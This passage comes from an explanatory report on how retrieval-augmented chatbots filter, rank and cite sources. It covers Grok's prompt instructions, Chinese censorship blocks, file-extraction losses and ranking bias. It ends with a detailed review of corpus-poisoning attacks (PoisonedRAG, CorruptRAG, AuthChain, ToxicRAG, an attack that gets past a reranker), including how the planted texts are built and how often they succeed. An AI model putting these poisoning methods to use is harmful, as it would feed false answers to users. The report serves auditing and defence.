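Such an instruction is output control when it applies to passages already in the prompt. But Grok also searches the web, and a model that reads the instruction before searching can choose queries and pages that keep the accusing articles from reaching it, which is intake control. An auditor who looked only at the retrieved pages might find nothing to object to, and would need the system prompt to see the cause.

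In July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt again, telling it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and encouraging politically incorrect views that it could substantiate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that an update two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and had criticised it for using Rolling Stone and Media Matters as sources.

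The July instruction is milder because it lowers the weight of a kind of source instead of excluding a conclusion, and it covers opinions, not reported facts. Some discount is reasonable, since many opinion articles are biased, but this one applies to only one group. If Grok treats a newspaper's opinion as biased and takes a think tank's at face value, its answers shift towards what think tanks tend to say. Users complained of a shift to the right, and one said that Grok had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation in an answer against electing more Democrats. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, blamed the new instructions. These individual examples don't show how much Grok's choice of sources changed overall.

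Hansen also pointed out that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full model update. A source filter in the prompt can be added and removed within days, so an auditor needs dated copies of earlier prompts as well as the current one.

### Blocks around the search step in Chinese services

Chinese law requires chatbot companies to keep forbidden content out of their answers. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS security conference, February 2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined where in their services companies block this content. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen with web search switched on. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions and put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for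 a total of 240. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they ran all 240 five times on each service, for 1,200 tests per service.

A script typed each question into a new chat in a web browser while the researchers captured and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server, to compare what the server sent with what the screen displayed. When they asked Qwen who leads China, for example, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen displayed only a content warning.

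The traffic also showed when each block occurred, because the server sends the search queries, search results and answer in separate messages. In a pre-search block, Baidu-Chat sent its search queries and then stopped without sending results. In a post-search block, a service sent the results and then an error or a refusal instead of an answer. The table gives the number of blocks on the two services that did this most.

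| Where the block fell | Kimi | Baidu-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| On the question, before any search step | 60 | 1 |
| After the search queries, before any results | 0 | 38 |
| After the results, before any answer | 121 | 69 |
| During or after the answer | 203 | 396 |
| Total | 384 | 504 |

Kimi blocked 121 times after a search, on 30 of the 240 questions, so it blocked each of those questions in about four runs out of five on average. Baidu-Chat blocked 69 times after a search, on 28 questions, and 38 times before a search, on 10 questions. DeepSeek also occasionally blocked after a search, while Doubao and Qwen blocked only at the question or answer stage.

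These blocks stop an answer around the search step, but they are not evidence that any service silently removed sources and answered from the rest. Some of the results suggest the opposite. Seven of the 33 domains that appeared most often in search results, including Wikipedia and the New York Times, are inaccessible in mainland China. Kimi retrieved Wikipedia pages and then answered in 157 tests, so it had no blanket ban on Wikipedia. But the researchers tested from their own university and from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and users inside China might get different results.

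Finding out whether a company silently removes pages requires comparing results, as Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has done across search engines. Inspecting the traffic between browser and server cannot settle the question, because a page that the company drops on its own servers never appears in that traffic.

Kimi's filter does more than scan the user's question. The researchers asked about "knat nam" and told the chatbot to reverse the letters. Kimi worked out that this meant Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, and retrieved pages about him before being blocked. The filter must have responded to something that appeared after the question, such as the rewritten search query or the pages.

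Switching search off removed the post-search blocks, and the models then answered from their training. Excluding questions that the services blocked at once, Kimi answered 67% of the time when it completed a search and 90.9% when it skipped one. DeepSeek answered 22.4% and 88.3% of the time, respectively. The services chose when to search, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Baidu-Chat showed the opposite pattern. Still, users of Kimi or DeepSeek may have to choose between a refusal and an answer with no sources to check.

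All five services have changed since then, and there is less evidence about the newer versions. In August 2025, China Media Project asked several chatbots about protests in the city of Jiangyou, where police had beaten demonstrators. GLM-4.5 and a newer Kimi model refused immediately. DeepSeek began to answer, but then the whole text disappeared. Baidu's Ernie displayed what looked like a prewritten notice stating that the claim of police violence was inaccurate.

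Government standards help explain how chatbots can react to news so quickly. According to China Media Project, companies must submit at least 10,000 forbidden keywords when they register a model and update the list at least once a week. A copy of the model running on someone's own computer doesn't get these updates. The controls also miss some material. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed answer about a deadly car attack outside a primary school using WeChat articles that were no longer online.

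### When the provider interrupts an agent

A block that a person sees as a refusal can look like a technical fault to an agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Quinn on Kimi K2.5, hosted by its maker, Moonshot AI. In February 2026 they asked Quinn about a news headline reporting that a Hong Kong court had jailed the media owner Jimmy Lai for 20 years. In its written reasoning, Quinn said it now had the information and listed the charges and the foreign governments that had condemned the sentence. Then the text broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred".

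The same thing happened when Shapira and colleagues asked Quinn about research on censorship in DeepSeek. Quinn found the paper and started a summary, which broke off with the same error. When they asked for help with the error, Quinn began a longer summary. It stopped in the middle of a sentence about DeepSeek's reasoning and ended with a line in Chinese saying that it could not answer for now and suggesting another question. That line makes a network fault unlikely, and they attribute the interruptions to the provider. They tried only a few topics on one agent, so their results don't show how common such interruptions are.

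Quinn had the evidence but lost the answer, which makes this output control. In a longer task, a lost answer could become an omission. Suppose an agent writes a report on press freedom in ten places and assigns each place to a helper model. If the helper for Hong Kong returns an unknown error, the agent may retry, give up and write about the other nine. The reader would find a chapter missing, with no refusal to explain it. Developers of such systems should log these errors by topic, because network faults should not affect Hong Kong more often than Norway. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so a developer can also run the same task on a copy hosted elsewhere and compare the results.

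### Text lost when software converts a file

A system can admit a document and still lose part of it. A program called an extractor usually converts a Word file to plain text before the model reads it. The file stores its main text in one part and its headers, footers and footnotes in others, so an extractor that opens only the main part leaves the rest out.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested which text extractors omit from files. Li placed a unique string at each location in test files where text can appear, ran ten widely used extractors on the files, and searched their output for the strings. Twelve kinds of text visible on the page were missing from at least one extractor's output. Two of the six Word extractors dropped six kinds each, including footers, footnotes and text boxes, while the best dropped one.

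In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, Li found footers in 56%, headers in 24%, footnotes in 13% and text boxes in 12%. Extracted numbers can also differ from the ones a reader sees. Excel can store 1,000,000 in a cell but display it as $1,000, and six of seven spreadsheet extractors output the stored number. About 7% of real spreadsheets contained a format that changes the displayed value in this way.

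In October 2026, Li gave eight AI products a manual with the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in the footer. Each product handled the file ten times. Gemini and three coding agents (Codex, Copilot CLI and Antigravity) missed the limit all ten times and gave no warning, and Claude missed it six times. ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code never missed it. Li wrote the file as an attack, but an honest author who puts a limit in the footer would get the same result.

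Nobody chooses this filter, and it works the same way whatever a document's viewpoint. It may still favour one side, because authors tend to put the finding in the main text and the exceptions in the notes. For example, the Tarvelin leaflet might have a footnote explaining that the trials excluded people with liver disease. After conversion, the stored passage would include only the finding that liver tests matched placebo, and checking the citation would not reveal the loss. An operator can test for this as Li did, by uploading a file with a different unique string in the footer, a footnote and a text box, then searching the stored passages for each string.

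### Why systems need filters

A system without filters would serve its users badly, though some critics treat any exclusion as censorship. Anyone can publish a page, and the invented hot-dog article was enough to change what two chatbots told people. An operator that admits everything leaves the choice of evidence to whoever publishes the most pages or tailors them best to the retriever. Filters also help defend against planted documents, and a phishing filter protects users who click on the citations.

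A good filter can also give the model more useful evidence by admitting fewer documents, because the model reads only a limited number of passages. If k is 3, every junk passage in the top three displaces a useful one. Three copies of the same advertisement could push A, B and C out of the Tarvelin answer, and a filter that removed the copies would bring both warnings back.

A shared system needs filters to protect privacy. Without permissions, an employee could learn about a colleague's illness by asking the company assistant, even without knowing which file to look for. A hospital or bank that couldn't enforce permissions would have to keep its records out of the system, so even staff entitled to see them couldn't search them there.

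The law may also require operators to filter sources. A court can order them to stop showing a page, a licence can limit who may read a database, and regulated industries need controls of the kind that Google sells. But a legally required filter can still leave the evidence unbalanced, as the Chinese blocks on political questions show. Readers still need to know how such a filter affects the answer.

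### A procedure for judging a filter

Several people may have set filters on the same system, so an auditor should first find out who set each one. This means asking for the lists in the request, the organisation's own list, dated copies of the system prompt, and the name of the search index. The auditor should also check whether the person who set each filter gains from a particular answer. A hospital and a drug manufacturer could use the same block-list, but the manufacturer's deserves a closer look if it excludes the regulator's documents.

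To test whether a filter depends on a document's viewpoint, one can take a document that it admits and write a second version with the opposite conclusion, keeping the origin, date and format the same. If the filter admits only one of them, it depends on viewpoint. The February 2025 instruction to Grok would fail this test.

An allow-list of manufacturers' websites would pass a test of whether the filter responds to a document's text, yet it would still remove most of the bad news. The auditor should therefore also count how many documents the filter rejects on each side. Suppose 50 documents report that Tarvelin harms the liver and 50 report that it doesn't. If the filter rejects 20 of the first group and 5 of the second, the reader sees 30 against 45, which makes evenly split evidence look reassuring. A reader who knows that the filter admitted 60% of the first group and 90% of the second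 can correct for this, since 30/0.6 and 45/0.9 are both 50, but knowing only that 25 documents are missing isn't enough.

Unequal counts don't prove that a filter is unfair. If 15 of the 20 rejected reports of harm were copies of one blog post, removing them improved the evidence. The auditor has to read a sample of the rejected documents to find out.

The third check is whether the user and the model know about the filter. The user needs to know to decide how far to trust the answer, and the model needs to know to interpret gaps in the evidence correctly. A vague hint isn't enough, as the tests by Min and colleagues showed. A clear notice would state that the search covered five named websites and that other sites may disagree. This keeps people from being misled, but it can't replace the missing evidence, so if the filter has removed every report of harm, the reader is still left without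 an answer.

Anyone examining a filter can ask its operator for a list of exclusions and a way to appeal them. A useful log records each rejected document's address, the rule that rejected it and the date. Some lists should stay private, because a public list of suspected phishing sites helps phishers and a list of restricted files reveals secrets. In those cases, the operator can show the full log to an independent auditor and publish only the number of rejections under each rule.

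An appeals process needs a deadline for decisions and someone who can restore a document. Publishers should be able to appeal when a filter mistakes their site for spam, and so should users who know of a relevant document that was excluded. Grok's users had no formal procedure and got the instruction removed by complaining in public, which worked because they could read it. A publisher on a private block-list may never learn that it has been blocked, so the operator should notify publishers when it blocks them, unless the notice would help an attacker.

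## Checking what ranking lets through

A document that passes every filter can still rank below the cutoff, which keeps it from the model just as a ban would. But no rule identifies such a document, and it doesn't appear in any log of rejected documents.

Suppose k is 5 and someone asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol while taking Tarvelin. Only one passage, from a hospital, warns against it. The operator installs a new version of the embedding model. For simplicity, assume the update lowers that passage's score by 0.03 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

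| Passage | View of alcohol | Old score | Old place | New score | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's leaflet | Safe | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Pharmacy page | Safe | 0.78 | 2 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Health magazine | Safe | 0.76 | 3 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Manufacturer's press release | Safe | 0.74 | 4 | 0.74 | 4 |
| Hospital report | Dangerous | 0.72 | 5 | 0.69 | 6 |
| Patient forum | Safe | 0.70 | 6 | 0.70 | 5 |

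The model used to receive one warning and now receives five reassuring passages. The operator may have installed the update because it improved average accuracy. But an operator who wanted to hide the warning could get the same result by subtracting 0.03 from every hospital page's score, and nobody could tell from the evidence set which had happened.

### How quickly citations fall with rank

Even retrieved pages have very unequal chances of influencing the answer. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to GPT-5.4 nano 13 times through OpenAI's developer interface, which returns a ranked list of the pages the model retrieved. The model consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages in first place, 12.2% of those in places 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. All 22,315 cited addresses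 were in the search results, so it cited no page that the search missed.

The list also changes from run to run. When Chen and Koudas compared two runs from the same day, the search queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. An auditor can therefore conclude very little from a page's absence from one answer. Ordinary search engines are little help in finding pages that ranked just below the cutoff, because 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

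### Pages that score well without the answer

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues tested which features of a text raise its score in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025). They took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact, and built pairs of texts that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. Retrievers gave higher scores to texts that were short, had the answer at the start, spelled a name exactly as the question did, or repeated the name.

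The preference for short texts probably comes from compression. These retrievers usually give a whole passage a single embedding, so every unrelated sentence dilutes the one that contains the answer.

The researchers then combined several of these features. One question asked who published the game Assassin's Creed Unity. One text repeated the title twice and added that the game had received mixed reviews. The other contained a sentence naming the publisher, Ubisoft, among unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, six standard retrievers scored the text with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. The rate was 7.6% for ColBERT, which keeps a separate embedding for every token, and 8.0% for ReasonIR, a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

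These choices affected the answers. GPT-4o mini was right 88.0% of the time and GPT-4o 93.6% when given the text with the answer. Both did slightly worse with the text that retrievers preferred than with no document at all. The abstract reports a 34% drop in performance, compared with no document, when the researchers added a false answer to the preferred text. Five of the six standard retrievers chose that false text every time.

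The test was deliberately extreme, and ordinary retrieval works much better. On real Google questions, the best of these retrievers placed about three-quarters of the relevant passages in the top ten. When Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 ordinary failures, they linked 33 to long documents, 11 to literal matching and only 2 to the position of the answer. An operator should therefore worry most about passages that are long or mix several subjects.

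These preferences could still favour one side, even though none of them concerns a document's viewpoint. A press release is short and has the drug's brand name in its first line. A hospital report may run to many pages, use the chemical name and leave side effects until near the end. A retriever with these preferences would tend to rank the press release higher on almost any question about the drug's safety.

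### Newer retrievers and rerankers

Newer models still have this problem. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for position bias, found that the bias is widespread in embedding models and grows with document length. Most of the models favoured early text, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured late text, so an operator who switches models may only change which part of a document gets overlooked.

Many systems reword the user's question before searching. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods on six retrievers. Simply asking a language model to rewrite the question reduced the biases by 54% overall, but failed when several biases combined, as in the Ubisoft example. Rewording can bring a question closer to a document's vocabulary, but it doesn't change the document's embedding.

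A reranker can read the question and the passages together, but it can only reorder the candidates it receives, so it cannot recover a passage that the retriever left out. Language models used as rerankers also favour passages near the start of their input, according to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026). If the system gives them passages in the retriever's order, they will partly reproduce the retriever's ranking.

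Ranking can also depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) started with a corpus written by people, had five language models answer questions from it, added the answers to the corpus and repeated this for ten rounds. The search systems consistently ranked machine-written text above human-written text. Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five passages fell by an average of 21.4% on one set of questions and 19.4% on another.

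The accuracy of the final answers stayed about the same, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed human-written pages disappearing from the evidence. The models in this simulation date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ now.

### A second selection after retrieval

A source can pass ranking and still contribute nothing to the answer. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each of 614 queries three times on both the website and the mobile app of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. They collected 160,860 records of cited sources and found that only 8.3% of the brands named in those sources also appeared in the answers.

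This figure is less severe than it sounds, because the sources behind an average answer named about 141 brands, too many for any readable answer to include. A brand named in only one source appeared in the answer 2.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a brand named in eleven or more. The pattern held for both rare and common brands, so fame alone does not explain it.

If claims behave like brands, a warning that appears in only one source will often be left out of the answer even when the retriever finds it. Repetition can be a good sign when independent sources have reached the same conclusion, but ten copies of a press release also count as ten sources. Zhen and colleagues observed these patterns without changing the sources, so they can't show that repetition caused the brands to appear.

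DeepSeek and Yuanbao mark citations in the text, but their answers never cited 39.3% of the sources they listed. A long source list can therefore make an answer look better supported than it is. The researchers work for Aidso, whose monitoring tool collected the data, and their figures leave out any sources that the services retrieved but did not display.

### Optimising pages for AI answers

A higher rank brings more citations, so companies now sell advice on how to rank higher. The industry calls this generative engine optimisation, after a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. That paper is also the source of the widely repeated claim that optimisation can raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of the field and explains what the 40% figure measured.

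For each of 10,000 queries, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results and rewrote one of them in various ways. They measured the share of the answer's words attributed to that source, giving more weight to words near the start. Adding quotations raised this share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. The model already had the page in every case, so the experiment did not test whether a rewrite helps a page get retrieved. Raising one source's share also lowered the share of others. Adding citations to a page raised its share by 115.1% if it ranked fifth, while the top-ranked page's share fell by 30.3%.

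Later studies are less encouraging for the industry. In C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark that Martinez describes, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same method. SAGEO Arena, from 2026, included the retrieval step that the original experiment left out. It found that rewriting the body of a page, which can make the page easier to quote, reduced its presence in the top 20 by about 9%, its presence in the top 10 after reranking by 16% and its final citations by 6%.

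Chen and Koudas used 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to test the usual advice on getting a page cited. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website. Popular websites use these blocks more often, so the difference across websites came from their popularity. Summary boxes, author details and page speed showed the same pattern.

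Among pages on the same website, those with a paragraph that more closely matched users' questions received more citations from ChatGPT, with 15.5% more for each standard deviation of improvement in the match. For titles, the difference was 14.1%. All the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages of the same site, while how often and how high ChatGPT's search ranked a page explained 32%.

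Publishers can't control part of that search, because the model writes its own queries. When ChatGPT would have recommended a brand for the question without searching, it included that brand in its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. A well-known manufacturer may therefore have an advantage before the retriever scores any pages. These results are correlations from two commercial markets and a small model, so they may not apply to questions about medicine or politics.

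### Where marketing becomes manipulation

Helpful editing and manipulation both work by changing the text that the model reads, so an operator can't separate them by technique alone. Martinez proposes four tests, and a page has to pass all of them:

- The facts and their qualifications remain true after the rewrite.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs readers and contains no hidden commands to the model.
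- The page discloses its commercial purpose and does not invent faults in competitors.

A manufacturer would pass if it put "Can I drink alcohol with Tarvelin?" in a heading and answered the question accurately, including the trial's limits. If it left out the sentence saying that the trial excluded heavy drinkers, it would fail the first test, even though every remaining sentence was true. If it invented a patient's testimonial, it would fail the second test, and the page would count as a document written to deceive.

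These tests judge one page at a time, so they miss the combined effect of many pages. Suppose the manufacturer publishes twenty accurate pages, each answering a slightly different question about alcohol. Every page passes, and together they fill the top five results and push out the hospital's warning. This resembles the clever arguer's method, except that the manufacturer also crowds out the other side. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of this industry, argues that governance must target concentration as well as disclosure. In this example, only a limit on concentration would help, because the manufacturer has disclosed everything.

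### Training a program to choose the evidence

Ordinary rerankers learn to pick passages that are relevant to the question. Some researchers instead train a selector, a program that picks a whole set of passages and earns a reward according to what the answering model does with it. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, reward sets that make the question neither too easy nor too hard. The answering model attempts the question several times with a given set, and p is the share of attempts it gets right. With a target of 0.5, the main part of the reward is:

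boundary reward = min(p / 0.5, (1 − p) / 0.5)

A set of passages that leads to the right answer half the time earns a reward of 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.2, and one that always succeeds earns 0. The selector also earns credit for the passages' original retrieval scores and loses some for choosing too many or too few passages. If its output is malformed, it gets zero.

The method penalises evidence that always works because the selector is meant to set practice questions. Sun and colleagues train the answering model on the difficult sets, then discard the selector and give the model ordinary retrieved passages. Across seven question sets, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 26.9% with plain retrieval, 28.0% with an ordinary reranker and 39.1% after this training. Standard fine-tuning reached 31.8%, so the method accounts for only part of the gain over plain retrieval.

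An operator could also keep a selector in service and reward it whenever the model answers correctly. That would be riskier for disputed questions because training needs an answer key. If the key lists "safe" as the correct answer about Tarvelin and alcohol, the selector gets more reward by dropping the hospital's warning. Whoever writes the key would then influence which evidence the model sees, without a block-list or a visible penalty on any source. Auditors should ask for the reward formula, the answer key and examples of disputed questions from the training data.

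### Checks an operator can run

An operator can vary k by asking the same question with k set to 3, 5, 10 and 20, several times at each setting because answers vary between runs. If the answer to the alcohol question changes when k goes from 5 to 6, the hospital's passage probably made the difference. A larger k isn't always better, since extra passages can distract the model and their order also affects the answer, but an answer that depends on one place in the ranking is worth checking.

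Running a keyword search and a second embedding model over the same corpus shows which passages only one of them finds. To test why a passage was missed, the operator can score its key sentence separately. Suppose the hospital report scores 0.69, but its warning sentence scores 0.79 on its own. Then the surrounding text kept the report out of the results, and splitting it into shorter passages may fix the problem. If the sentence alone also scores 0.69, the wording is a more likely cause, and the operator can try replacing the drug's chemical name with its brand name.

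For each question, the system can log the 15 passages ranked just below the cut, along with their scores, the rewritten query, and the versions of the retriever and reranker. It should save the list both before and after reranking to show which component dropped a passage. With this log, the operator in the first example could have compared the results from before and after the update and seen that the warning had dropped to sixth place.

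Operators that buy search from another company can check its ranking only as far as the data it returns allows. Chen and Koudas's method works with OpenAI's interface, which returns a ranked list, but Gemini's interface returns only the queries and the sources used. Operators should also test the version their users have. Zhen and colleagues found that the app and website of the same Chinese service shared only about half of their source domains.

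**Measuring diversity above and below the cut.** A simple way to measure publisher diversity is to count how often each domain appears, as *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) does for the sources that two search engines display. Summing the squares of the publishers' shares then gives a concentration index, which is 0.20 for five passages from five publishers and 1 for five passages from one publisher. In the alcohol example, the manufacturer supplies two of the five passages, so the index is 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28. The update replaced the hospital with the forum, which left the index unchanged, so counting publishers alone would have missed the loss of the only warning.

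To check whether ranking pushes one viewpoint down, the operator needs to label each passage's viewpoint, by hand or with a model whose labels someone has checked. Suppose that 6 of the top 20 passages warn against alcohol and none of them is in the top five. If viewpoint had nothing to do with rank, this would happen about 13% of the time, so one such question is weak evidence. The same pattern on three unrelated questions in a row would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Even then, the warnings might rank lower because they are longer or less relevant, so the operator should read them and rescore their key sentences before suspecting that someone has tampered with the ranking.

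## Assessing the threat from planted documents

People who control neither the filters nor the ranking can still change an answer by adding documents to the corpus. Laboratory tests of this attack, called corpus poisoning, often report success on more than 90% of targeted questions. Of two audits of real chatbots, both about the same network of Russian propaganda sites, one found false claims in 33% of answers and the other in 5%. Much of the difference between these figures comes from the testers' assumptions about the attacker, the questions and the competing documents.

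### Retrieval and adoption

A planted document changes an answer only if the retriever puts it in the evidence set and the model then adopts its claim. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, a paper they first posted in 2024, derived both conditions from a formal statement of what the attacker wants. The attacker picks M questions, Q₁ to Q_M, and a false answer Rᵢ for each. D is the genuine corpus and G is the set of planted texts. The attacker chooses G to make this quantity as large as possible:

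(1/M) × Σᵢ I( LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ )

E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G) is the set of top-k passages retrieved for question i once the planted texts are in the corpus, and LLM(…) is the model's answer from those passages. I is 1 if that answer is the attacker's and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. If someone targets four questions about Tarvelin and the assistant gives the false answer to three, the rate is 0.75.

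An attacker who can't see the corpus or the model can't calculate which texts would be best to plant, so Zou and colleagues wrote each text in two parts. One part resembles the question, to get the text retrieved, and the other supports the false answer. They compared these texts with simpler ones on Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries, planting five texts per question and retrieving five texts for the model to read (k = 5).

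| Planted text | Share of the top five it filled | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question and nothing else | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| The false claim, with nothing added to help retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

The first two texts reached the model but contained no claim for it to adopt. The plain false claim filled only about half the places among the retrieved texts, yet it succeeded on 69% of questions. It succeeded on every question in HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several articles. An ordinary false article can therefore mislead the model without any technical trick, which matters for the live web, where most false articles are of this kind.

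### What PoisonedRAG measured

Zou and colleagues tested two versions of an attack. In the version that gives the attacker less access, the attacker can't read the corpus, query the model or see the retriever, but knows the question and can add five texts to the corpus for it. They targeted 100 factual questions from each of three sets, with corpora of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, and tried eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The success rate was between 88% and 99% for every combination of model and question set. Letting the attacker see the retriever's parameters made little difference.

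A large corpus gave no real protection. When repeated on 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. Adding millions of passages about other subjects does not lower the ranking of the planted ones.

The choice of five texts and k = 5 made the attack look stronger, because the planted texts could fill the entire evidence set. A model that repeats a claim made by all five of its passages is doing what its designers intended. With k = 50, about 10% of the retrieved passages were planted, and the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high but less than half the rate at k = 5. The attack also did worse against an agent that ran its own searches, succeeding on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three sets.

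The scoring was also lenient. Zou and colleagues counted any response containing the attacker's answer as a success, so a response that mentioned the false claim only to reject it could count. When they read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on the Google questions fell from 97% to 92%. The correction is small, but it would matter more with models that often discuss conflicting sources.

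Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 other questions after planting the texts. Only 0.3% of them retrieved a planted text, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors average accuracy would therefore not notice the attack.

### One planted document, and systems with rerankers

When a system retrieves five passages (k = 5), an attacker who can plant only one text controls at most one of them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack designed for this case. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) then introduced AuthChain, and *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third method. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added a reranker to the system and then presented an attack built to get past it.

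| Attack | Texts per question | What the attacker must know | Models tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | The question | Eight, up to GPT-4 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | The question and its correct answer | Four, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 84–98% |
| AuthChain | 1 | The question | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–90% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | The question | Four small models | 61–91% |
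| Yang and colleagues' attack | 5 | The question and the reranker's parameters | Three small models, behind a reranker | 50–89% |

CorruptRAG plants a text that presents the correct answer as out of date, which gives the model a reason to discount the genuine passages. The attacker can find the correct answer by asking the system. With one planted text per question, PoisonedRAG succeeded only 52% to 83% of the time on the same models. Raising the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30 barely reduced CorruptRAG's success rate, so outnumbering the planted text did not help much.

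Zhang and colleagues also counted how many genuine passages a planted text competes with. For 50 of the Google questions, they had a model judge which of the top five passages were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, so a single planted text often competed with one or two.

AuthChain adds recent dates and claims of backing from respected institutions. *One Shot Dominance* tests the effect of these additions on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, mixing false documents with correct ones. The table shows how often GPT-4o then gave the false answer.

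| Share of documents that were correct | Plain false documents | With claims of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| Two-thirds | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| Three-quarters | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Correct documents protected GPT-4o well against plain falsehoods but poorly against falsehoods that cited an authority. The model could not check whether the cited institution had made the claim. A system that could look up the original statement would remove much of the advantage of citing an authority, but few RAG systems do so before answering.

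AuthChain's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61% when three related exchanges came before the targeted question. The researchers suggest that the earlier exchanges may contain support for the correct answer. Most chatbot users don't ask isolated trivia questions, so the lower figures may be closer to ordinary use.

**ToxicRAG** surrounds the false answer with an invented account of why experts changed their minds. Its results need the most caution because Lu and colleagues tested the Google questions on a small index, with only 115 to 127 genuine passages instead of the full collection's 2.7 million. The index also held all 100 planted documents, one for each question, so nearly half of it was planted. Planted documents, including those written for other questions, made up 47% of the average evidence set.

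Lu and colleagues ran each test once, and their figures vary considerably. They report a success rate on the Google questions of 88% in one table and 71% in another, both with Llama 3 8B and the same retriever and k. This 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of 5 to 9 points over the next-best attack on those questions. They also used the same model to write the planted documents and to judge whether the attack had worked. They acknowledge most of these limits and say that their results don't describe searches of the full collections.

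The three papers also report different success rates for PoisonedRAG, an older attack. With one planted text on the Google questions, it succeeded 52% to 69% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 44% to 67% in Chang and colleagues' tests, and 30% to 46% in Lu and colleagues' tests. The models, corpora and scoring differed, so an operator can't assume that a success rate from one test setup applies to another system.

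Reranking the retrieved passages can make planted documents less effective. Yang and colleagues trained a reranker on 1,000 questions with no attacks among them. It kept five of the 100 passages the retriever returned. On the Google questions with Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 85.8% to 3.0% for one version of CorruptRAG and from 72.6% to 34.8% for PoisonedRAG. Unlike the retriever, a reranker can mark down a passage that matches the question's wording but is incoherent.

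Part of this protection may come from adding the user's question to every candidate before reranking, as Yang and colleagues did. This cancels the advantage of planted texts that contain the question. Few operators are likely to do this, and a reranker without this step might stop fewer attacks.

Their own attack uses more coherent text and then alters about 1% of the characters, choosing the changes that most raise the reranker's score. This requires access to the reranker's parameters, which is realistic when an operator uses a public model. Without that access, the attack still succeeded on 35% to 87% of questions. With a single planted text, the full version succeeded on 58.6% of the Google questions and 31.6% of those in MS-MARCO, a set built from web pages. But the models were weak even without an attack. Llama 3 8B, with the same reranker, answered only 37.4% of the Google questions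 correctly, so it often had no correct answer for the planted one to displace.

### What the laboratory tests take for granted

All five attacks target questions with one short, checkable answer, and none of the papers tested a model near today's best. The attacker always knows the question in advance, but the exact wording is not essential. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, PoisonedRAG's success on the Google questions fell only from 97% to 87%, and AuthChain's fell by a few points at most.

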